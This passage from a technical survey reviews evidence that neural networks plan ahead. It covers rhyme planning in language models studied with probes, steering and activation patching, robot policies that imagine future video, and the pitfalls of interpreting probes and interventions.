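Hanna and Ameisen used an earlier probing experiment to show why the causal conditions matter. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four animals would appear, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in most layers of Llama-3 8B. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

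### The rabbit and the habit

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. They then traced which features increased the activity of which others. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features later made Haiku more likely to write "rabbit" and, through features for making comparisons, "like".

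When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

In another test, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". Neither word had to rhyme with the first line, so the inserted features weren't merely a cue for the rhyme.

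The study's main weakness is its narrow scope. It looked in detail at a few poems by one model, whose weights are not public, and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The method might have missed such features in the other poems, or the model might not always plan.

### Steering 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that works on any model with public weights. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

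To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of many first lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line without further intervention. In one example, the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "rain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain".

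In almost every model, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the original rhyme without steering. The two exceptions were among the worst at rhyming without steering.

To test whether the rest of the line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. Without the first line, only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme. For example, "And stood for years, enduring sun and" still makes "rain" likely. In all the models, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. Completions of lines written under steering had the new rhyme nearly as often as completions of ordinary lines had the old one.

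Maar and colleagues conclude that hidden planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

They also found signs of planning in answers to questions. For example, when they steered a model from "elephant" towards "whale", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This worked to some extent in all 23 models.

A harder test asked how many keys were left after four of seven were lost. Gemma 3 27B normally began "Now there are 3". Steering towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well in this example, and it changed the number much less often across the test questions as a whole.

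The plans are also rather vague. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Before they start the second line, these models seem to represent its final sound more firmly than any particular final word.

### "An accountant" and a poor couplet

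Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. As in the Haiku study, they broke the models' activations into features.

The simplest task had 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". The correct answer needed "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

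In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. The researchers set these features to zero in examples a model had got right, and "an" became less likely. They multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong, and "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default. Boosting random features didn't help.

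A planned word such as "accountant" acts largely through other features, including some that promote "an", rather than promoting "an" directly because the two words so often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. There is a similar result for sentences about animals, where the model has to write "is" before "1 dog" but "are" before "3 dogs". Treating "an accountant" as one long word wouldn't explain that result.

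Small models failed that task with outputs like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer when choosing the verb.

The results for couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The two largest models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the representation of the rhyme affected a word that came much later.

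They then checked whether the earlier words in the line led up to the new rhyme. They took the second line that the model wrote under steering and the one it wrote normally, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often with either line.

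The features suggest that these models mostly improvise, starting the second line with little preparation. Features that detect the approaching end of the line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words too soon. When they suppressed the features, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously got right.

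A few couplets showed more preparation, with a feature for "night" active before the model wrote "in the night". Inserting such features into children's stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs made sense, included the word and had wording that prepared for it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. During training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model would have to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage planning. Maar and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions tended to raise their measures of planning, although that doesn't show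 which part of the training was responsible.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model keeps the information that determines the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

In the largest model of each family, a probe trained to predict the last word of a couplet's second line did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of that line. In Gemma-3, this advantage appeared at every size and rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Probes on general text could predict little about a word eight tokens ahead, so the information seems to be present at the line break because the text is a couplet.

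Ma and Rui then used activation patching to see whether the models used it. They took pairs of first lines that differed in the final word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", patched activations from the second into the first, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". This table shows the results for some of the models when they replaced every layer's activations at one token:

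| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the effect at the line break peaked at 63%, in layer 33 of 62. The effect of changing the last word fell sharply around layer 30, as the effect at the line break rose. The model apparently copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break at about that depth.

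They traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. Changing any one head had no measurable effect, but changing what all five carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

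The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples of each, so the 63% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). But the other models' results are so close to zero that their difference from Gemma-3-27B is hard to doubt.

In those other models, the rhyme may be readable at the line break only because attention heads there attend to the previous word. To produce the rhyme, the models use the last word of the line directly, regardless of what those heads copy.

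### Why the results seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues call hidden planning universal, while Ma and Rui found a working plan at the line break in one of 14 models. Much of this disagreement arises because they looked in different places.

Steering a model at the last word of a poem's first line can change the rhyme in the second line whether the model plans ahead or only remembers what it has to rhyme with. The steering is much like changing a word on a poet's page. A poet who has ended the first line with "fright" might write the second without thinking about the rhyme, then look back at the page on reaching the end. If somebody had changed "fright" to "fear" in the meantime, the second line would rhyme with "fear".

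The researchers' results mostly agreed when they intervened at the same place. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, but they found that changing the last word of the first line worked in nearly all their models, with the smallest Qwen the clear exception. Anthropic's researchers located Haiku's plan at the line break, but Maar and colleagues point out that the Anthropic team didn't analyse the last word of the first line, so Haiku may use both positions.

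A rhyme stored at the line break could be just a reminder of how the line should end, with no effect on the words before the ending. Ma and Rui measured only how the line ended, so their experiment can't rule this out. Maar and colleagues tested for such an effect in Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the line break made the rest of the line lead to the new rhyme nearly as well as steering at the last word did.

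The conflict over Qwen-3 is harder to explain, because Maar and colleagues found preparation for the rhyme in models where Hanna and Ameisen found almost none. The two groups' tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, which pushed it towards the new rhyme whether or not the earlier words helped. They also acknowledge that their method of finding rhyme features misses some.

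The amount of preparation matters too. A model could pass Maar and colleagues' test by preparing only in the last two or three words, because "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely. In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually influenced word choice only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen describe something similar in Qwen-3, which retrieves the rhyme late and occasionally sets up a short phrase for it.

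All four studies support the claim that information from the end of the first line can determine a word many tokens later. They are also consistent with some models preparing for that word, at least over a short distance. The three studies that compared model sizes found more signs of planning in larger models. The claim that all models with at least 1 billion parameters plan holds only if remembering a rhyme and preparing for it a word or two ahead counts as planning. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word before starting the line, and builds the line around it, comes mainly from Haiku.

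None of the studies shows a model comparing possible endings. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku at the line break, and the model ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". This resembles the competition between routes in the Sokoban agent.

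## Robot policies with and without an imagined future

In the rhyming studies, researchers had to search a language model's activations for a forecast before they could change it. Designers build a forecast into some robot policies, as a video of what the robot's cameras will see next. Researchers can therefore train one version of a policy that uses this video when it acts and another that doesn't, and compare them.

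These policies are called world action models. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) define one as a policy that couples its choice of actions to a prediction of future observations. They note that it does not have to contain a separate world model when it acts.

In a typical design, the video depends on the current image o and the instruction l, and the actions a then depend on the video v:

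p(v | o, l), followed by p(a | o, l, v)

If the instruction is to pick up a cup, the video shows the cup rising, and the rest of the policy computes the movements that would lift it. This is look-ahead, but the video shows only one future, not what would happen if the robot knocked the cup over.

Most world action models start from a video generator that has learned from a huge amount of ordinary video. To train it, researchers mix real future frames y with random noise ε:

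y(τ) = (1 − τ)y + τε

The mixture is a clean picture when τ is 0 and pure noise when τ is 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − y, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps, often ten. A smaller network generates the robot's next few movements by the same method. Video contains far more numbers than movements do, so generating it takes most of the robot's computing time.

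### Training on video but acting without it

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) examines whether a robot needs to predict video when it acts or benefits mainly from having learned to do so. Its policy joins a video generator with 5 billion parameters to an action network with 1 billion. The policy learns to predict both future frames and actions, but the action network can read only the activations for the current image. Leaving out the future frames when the robot acts therefore doesn't change its actions.

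The Fast-WAM paper compares its model with three variants, keeping the generator and the training as similar as possible. RoboTwin is a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO is a set for a one-armed robot.

| Version | Video in training | Video when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
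| Video generated first | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Learning to predict video raised Fast-WAM's success rate by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Generating video while acting changed the rate by about one point at most. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the other three versions. The version that generated video before acting succeeded most often, but took 810 milliseconds to produce its next movements, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM.

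The averages don't show how widely results varied between tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, while the two versions with imagined video succeeded in about half. Fast-WAM moved a stapler onto a pad in about 70% of trials, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two. The imagined video may have helped with some tasks and misled the action network in others.

### Unfamiliar scenes and tasks

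Fast-WAM's simulated tests used tasks it had trained on. Zhou, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026). They used Fast-WAM's generator and settings, and their two policies differed only in whether the action network could read the future frames.

| Test | With video when acting | Without video when acting |
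|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changes to cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40–50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, with no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with videos but no recorded actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

In the last test, the researchers trained only the video part of each policy on the videos of the new tasks. One policy's action network could turn the improved forecasts into movements, because it had learned from other tasks which movements produce which changes. The other policy's action network still used the current image, processed by the retrained video part, but the retraining hardly helped. The forecast is therefore partly separable from the rest of the policy, since training on new videos alone could change the forecast and the robot then acted on it.

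Results were similar on a real two-armed robot. Both policies scored about 87% on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the lighting, layout or background, the policy with video scored 68.3% and the one without it 25.2%.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. They trained policies on DROID, a dataset of 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes, and tested them in new environments. A policy that generated video before acting succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials, compared with 9.2% for a Fast-WAM-type policy. On a real robot, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. In a task of putting three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM-type policy placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes handled the wrong object, or abandoned the right one after a missed grasp.

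### One frame, three seconds ahead

GlanceWAM (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) generates a single frame about every three seconds, rather than a continuous video. The frame shows what the robot's cameras should see about three seconds later. GlanceWAM generates it in the background while the robot keeps moving, and uses it for about four short series of movements.

The researchers tested the policy on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, using kitchens and objects that weren't in its training data. It succeeded 72.2% of the time. A version that learned to predict video but didn't look ahead when acting succeeded 64.4% of the time. Letting the action network read more of the video network's layers accounts for 0.7 of the 7.8 percentage points between them, so the look-ahead itself accounts for about 7.1.

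Wang and colleagues also replaced a trained policy's look-ahead with zeros, and its success rate fell from 71.5% to 61.6%. The policy clearly relied on the imagined frame. But a robot needs such a frame less than this drop suggests, because the version trained without look-ahead succeeded more than 61.6% of the time.

In another test, the policy received the correct frame but was told that the frame was only a moment away. This reduced success to 61.8%, so the policy used both what the frame showed and when that was supposed to happen.

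The robot also did better when the frame showed a moment further ahead. It succeeded 66.3% of the time with frames showing the scene 1.4 seconds later and 71.6% with frames three seconds later, probably because little changes in a kitchen in a second or so. The sharpness of the frames hardly mattered, since the robot did almost as well with frames made in one step, which smeared the arm and the object it was handling, as with frames made in ten.

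GlanceWAM's forecast is inspectable. The policy uses the predicted frame as a list of numbers, but the generator's decoder, which only draws what those numbers describe, can turn it into a picture. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the pictures have coarse textures but the correct layout, with doors closed and objects on the right surfaces.

### Forecasts without pictures

A policy might not need a finished picture of the future. Zhou and colleagues took a policy that normally generated video in ten steps and ran its video part only once, on pure noise. The action network then used the activations from that pass. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this beat the policy without future frames by 8 to 90 percentage points across four tests. Running the other nine steps added at most 1.8 points.

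Pure noise contains no information about the future, so the forecast has to come from the network's processing. The network is trying to predict ε − y. When its input is pure noise, it can copy ε from the input, but it has to work out y from the current image and the instruction. Training penalises the square of the error, so the best possible prediction is:

ε − E[y | o, l]

E is the average over all possible futures. If half the demonstrations reach around the left of a cup and half around the right, this average shows a faint arm on each side. The activations can therefore contain a blurred forecast before the network generates anything.

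Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, tried much the same method with a different video generator. The method raised success under changed conditions only from 53.6% to 58.5%. They then gave the policy an extra training signal, a compact description of how the scene changed in each demonstration. Success was 54.8% with this signal alone and 76.7% with the signal and the method combined. A general forecast of the scene may not help a robot much until training emphasises the changes its own movements cause.

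A single pass over random noise failed on DROID, with a success rate below 3% in simulation. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in training. If a recorded arm went left around a cup but the noise leads to a video of it going right, the action network has to learn "go left" from a forecast of going right. Finishing the video doesn't help, because it still shows the arm going right.

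Their solution was to find the noise that would have generated the real future. If z₀ is the recorded future and z₁ is its matching noise, then:

z₁ = z₀ + v(z₀)

Here v is a change that the video network learns to predict in one step, and it also learns the reverse change. During training, the action network reads the activations from a pass that starts at z₁, so the forecast matches the recorded actions. When the robot acts, there is no recorded future. The policy starts from random noise instead, which determines which possible future it forecasts, and it never generates the video.

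This policy, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, almost as often as the one that generated video first. On a real robot, a version with a faster action network succeeded in 85.0% of trials (51 of 60), compared with 80.0% (48 of 60) for the policy that generated video. That difference is too small to show that iWAM is better, but the faster version took about a sixth as long to produce its movements.

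A researcher could generate the video from the noise that iWAM used and watch it, but that wouldn't prove that the action network relied on what the video showed. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy that reads a video network's internal features may be using real information about the future or just features that correlate with the task.

iWAM doesn't plan in the strict sense either, because it draws one future and acts on it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a later version could draw several, estimate the value of each and choose the best.

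### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how familiar the test conditions were. All three studies that compared policies with and without imagined video on familiar LIBERO tasks found that they did about equally well. The large gaps appeared in changed scenes, new environments and new tasks. RoboTwin's test scenes were varied, but Fast-WAM had trained on 25,000 demonstrations in similarly varied scenes.

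The variety of the training data probably matters too. Kapoor and colleagues found that randomly generated futures differed from the recorded ones over ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO. In a LIBERO scene, the current image and the instruction largely determine what a demonstrator does next, so a policy can learn to produce the movements directly from them. Even in altered LIBERO scenes, generating video first improved average success by only 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the training method.

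How far ahead a policy forecasts explains less. GlanceWAM's advantage shrank to about two points when it predicted a frame 1.4 seconds ahead, so a short forecast might explain why imagination added little in Fast-WAM's tests. But Zhou and colleagues kept Fast-WAM's video-length settings and still found large gaps in unfamiliar conditions.

A policy can also cope with such conditions without imagining video. Zhou and colleagues tested π0.5, which goes directly from images and instructions to actions and was trained on a large amount of robot data. It scored 84.4% when they changed the cameras, lighting and other conditions, compared with 79.5% for their best policy with a forecast, which had no such training. On the simulated DROID tasks, however, π0.5 scored 65.0%, well below iWAM. Zhou and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings hold for larger models or for world action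 models trained on more robot data.

### What is left after removing the video

Fast-WAM shows that a robot can act well on familiar tasks without a readable forecast. The policy may still have a world model, because learning to predict video also changed the policy's weights.

During training, the video part predicts future frames from the activations for the current image, and the action network uses the same activations. Training therefore encourages the network to store information there that helps it predict the future, like the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues looked for in language models. This information could include what happens to a cup when a gripper pushes it, which would be part of an implicit world model. It could also be a more accurate record of where the cup is now, which would help with both prediction and action. The 8-point benefit from video training on RoboTwin fits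 either explanation. Distinguishing between them would require probes and interventions on those activations.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) would count both as implicit world models, because it applies the term to any learned knowledge of the world that guides behaviour, such as knowing that objects persist. Under the narrower definition, the network must also represent what different actions would lead to.

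The failures on DROID show that a video network can hold useful predictions that the action network doesn't use. The policy that generated video first produced videos of the new environments that were good enough to guide its actions. The Fast-WAM policy was built on the same kind of generator, but its action network had learned to act from the current image alone, and the policy failed in those environments.

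### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tried the opposite experiment, adding a world model to agents that had been working without one. They tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that take in images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

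At each step, the agent could act in the environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. The copy was a perfect world model, fully separable from the agent, and its predictions were easy to read. But the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

With the simulator, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell slightly in navigation. (The DRC agent solved almost all of its Sokoban levels without a simulator, though it had trained on the game and its levels were different from GPT-5's.) Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in more than 99% of tasks, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used it in only 7%. When the researchers required agents to simulate each action before taking it, average performance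 fell on every task.

Agents often got stuck in loops, kept making new plans without acting on them, or misread the simulator's output. Those that ran more simulations tended to do worse. The extra simulations may not have caused the worse results, since an agent that is already stuck may run more of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may use a simulator better.

The agents probably failed because they had never trained with the simulator; its accuracy can't explain the failures. The action networks in world action models, by contrast, learn from thousands of examples how to turn a forecast into movements. Similarly, the performance of MuZero agents collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues gave them a perfect simulator and a different search. Qian and colleagues propose training agents to use the simulator, with rewards for informative simulations and penalties for repeated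 ones.

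## What internal evidence can show about planning

When a robot policy is designed to generate video of the future, researchers know where to find its forecast. Most networks have no component built for forecasting, so researchers rely on probes and interventions to find out whether they plan. It is easy to conclude too much from the results, whether for or against planning.

### From a readable future to a plan

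One tempting argument runs:

1. A probe can predict later events from the network's present activations.
2. If a probe can do this, the network represents those events.
3. If the network represents those events, it uses the representation when it chooses.
4. If the network uses a representation of later events when it chooses, it is planning.

Therefore, the network plans.

Only the opening premise is an experimental result. The rest are general rules, and all of them have exceptions.

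### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to compute something the network never computed, as the decoder did when it computed a weather forecast from the umbrella agent's activity. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The language model had no reason to represent random labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have learned them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

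selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose that one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another scores 93% and 60%. The first is more accurate, but the second has a selectivity of 33 points rather than 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes on one layer of the language model ELMo were about as accurate as probes on a random representation, but much more selective.

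According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, low selectivity leaves unclear what the probe relied on. It doesn't prove that the network lacks the information.

Another check is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If that probe does just as well, the network may not have computed the information the probe detects. Bush and colleagues ran this check on the Sokoban board and kept their probes small, with 160 parameters for a single square and 1,440 for a patch of nine. The probes trained on the raw board did far worse, which is good evidence that the agent had computed the routes.

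Even untrained layers can transform an input in ways that make more of it readable to a probe, so a good probe score should also be compared with the score on an untrained network. The probe that found Leela's third move scored much higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time picked out brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probes, and even some causal methods, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against a specific alternative account of what the network computes.

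### When the present gives away the future

A probe can predict rain from the internal activations of an umbrella agent even if the agent represents only how dark the sky is. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one wouldn't show that the agent doesn't represent rain, because training may well have taught the network to represent darkness.

A better test would hold the present fixed by using only mornings with equally dark skies and checking whether the probe still predicts which ones will turn wet. If the agent represents only darkness, the probe will do no better than chance.

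*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such controls. Its probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

The researchers therefore trained control probes on altered labels. In one control, all states at the same position got the same random label, so a probe could predict it only by detecting the position. In another, a probe could succeed only by predicting each position's success rate. The real probes did better than this second control in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on, so they were using information besides position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, they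 scored higher than the control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers can't always tell which present facts might reveal the answer. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, suggests also comparing a probe with the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences. In the Leela experiments, filtering out chess puzzles that a much smaller network could solve served a similar purpose by removing many puzzles with an obvious answer.

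### Information that the network doesn't use

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the network may not use the information the probe reads, as with the rhyme at the line break in most of the language models that Ma and Rui tested. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which probes could read a property that did not help with the network's own task.

This is why researchers intervene. But a disturbance can change a choice in many ways, so they need to know how often an arbitrary one would have the same effect. Random directions also often sent the Sokoban agent along the longer path. The probe's directions counted as evidence only because they did so about three times as often.

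An intervention that improves a model's performance is often more informative than one that damages it, because a random change can easily break a calculation but is unlikely to repair one. Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off random features occasionally made a model worse at choosing between "a" and "an". Boosting the features for "accountant" improved the model's choices, but boosting random features did not.

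### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also produce activity that would never occur on a real input. Suppose that one layer of the umbrella network outputs two numbers, a and b, and that on real mornings the point (a, b) is always within a distance of 1 from the origin. One morning gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A researcher who copies a from the first run into the second gets (1, 1), which no real morning produces because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the origin.

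Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive patching of this kind must produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box lined up with the axes. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common intervention methods. Some experiments multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15, which makes such states more likely.

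An unnatural state isn't always a problem. If the next layer uses only a − b, adding the same amount to both numbers has no effect. But suppose that a later unit computes:

max(0, a + b − 1.5)

On real mornings, a + b is never more than 1.41, so this unit always outputs zero. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output favours taking the umbrella, the patch will change the agent's choice, but through a pathway that is never active on real mornings. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious".

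To test whether researchers could detect these cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted similar units in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The units stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models gave the same answers as before. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted units. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

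Measuring how far the changed activity was from natural activity did not detect these false successes. On the pronoun task, two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activity than the genuine ones.

A more useful method was to limit later neurons to the values they take on natural inputs and measure how much of the choice disappeared. Scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. In the three larger models, they fell to 0.39–0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

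Interventions optimised to change the answer are especially risky. Liu and Chen trained a method to search for a direction in the activations that would switch the model's answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the successful switches relied mainly on those pathways. A comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal this, because a random direction is unlikely to activate a pathway that an optimised search can find.

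These pathways were artificial, so the experiment can't show how common they are in ordinary networks. When Liu and Chen examined unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one subject-verb agreement test, after they had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Their check can also miss unnatural combinations of normal values, so the true rates could be higher.

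### Checking the steps in between

If a network is working towards an outcome, changing that outcome should also change the steps that lead to it. A hidden pathway that directly favours the final answer would not be expected to change those steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore showed good evidence of planning when it stopped writing "like a starving" after researchers suppressed "rabbit". So did the Sokoban agent when it worked out the rest of a long route after researchers had marked only its start.

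Bush and colleagues combined such interventions with probes and observations of the route forming. A stray correlation might make a probe succeed, and a large disturbance might change the behaviour, but neither is likely to produce a connected route that improves with more computing time.

Testing a result with a different kind of intervention makes it less likely that the result is a side effect of one method. Ma and Rui, for example, got the same pattern in the largest model of each family when they used steering vectors instead of activation patching.

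### Do these tests assume a world model?

Richens and colleagues have a different concern about intervention tests. A researcher looking for a world model may change the activity that seems to represent the state of the world, and count it as evidence of a model if the agent acts as though the world had changed. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that responds well to every relevant change must already have a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues therefore warn that using such responses to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning".

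Suppose a researcher erases an agent's signal for "rain" and the agent still takes its umbrella. The signal might not belong to any model of the weather. Or the agent might have such a model but also a habit of taking an umbrella when the sky is dark, and the habit might have led it to take the umbrella. To conclude that there is no model, the researcher has to assume that an agent with a model would act on it consistently.

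The warning matters less when an agent responds as predicted, because the researcher has observed the response instead of assuming it. When researchers changed the taxi network's position, it usually turned towards the destination from its new intersection. This is a finding about the network, but 200 such trials don't show that it would respond sensibly to every possible change.

### Using a forecast without planning

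Even a perfect intervention may show only that a policy looks ahead. For example, a robot that generates one video and follows it uses a representation of the future, but it has no alternative to compare it with.

To test for planning, researchers would need to find what the network predicts for at least two actions, change one prediction, and see whether the choice changes to match. For example, an umbrella agent that compares outcomes should leave its umbrella at home if someone changes its prediction for doing so from "wet" to "dry". An agent that makes a forecast and has a fixed response to it would have no separate prediction for each action to edit. Researchers similarly looked for a stored value for each plan in the Sokoban agent but did not find one.

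### How much two tests should change a belief

This example uses invented numbers to show how much more evidence of planning a good intervention can add than a probe. Suppose that 20% of networks of a certain kind plan. A probe for future events succeeds on 95% of those that plan and 60% of those that don't, because it can often infer future events from present facts. A patching test succeeds on 70% of networks that plan and 5% of those that don't. The example assumes that the two tests' results are independent among networks that plan, and also among those that don't.

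Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability of planning divided by the probability of not planning:

new odds = old odds × P(result if it plans) / P(result if it doesn't)

The odds start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A positive probe multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, which gives about 0.40, or a probability of 28%. The researcher then runs the patching test:

| Patching result | Calculation | Probability of planning |
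|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.40 × 0.70/0.05 ≈ 5.5 | 85% |
| Negative | 0.40 × 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.125 | 11% |

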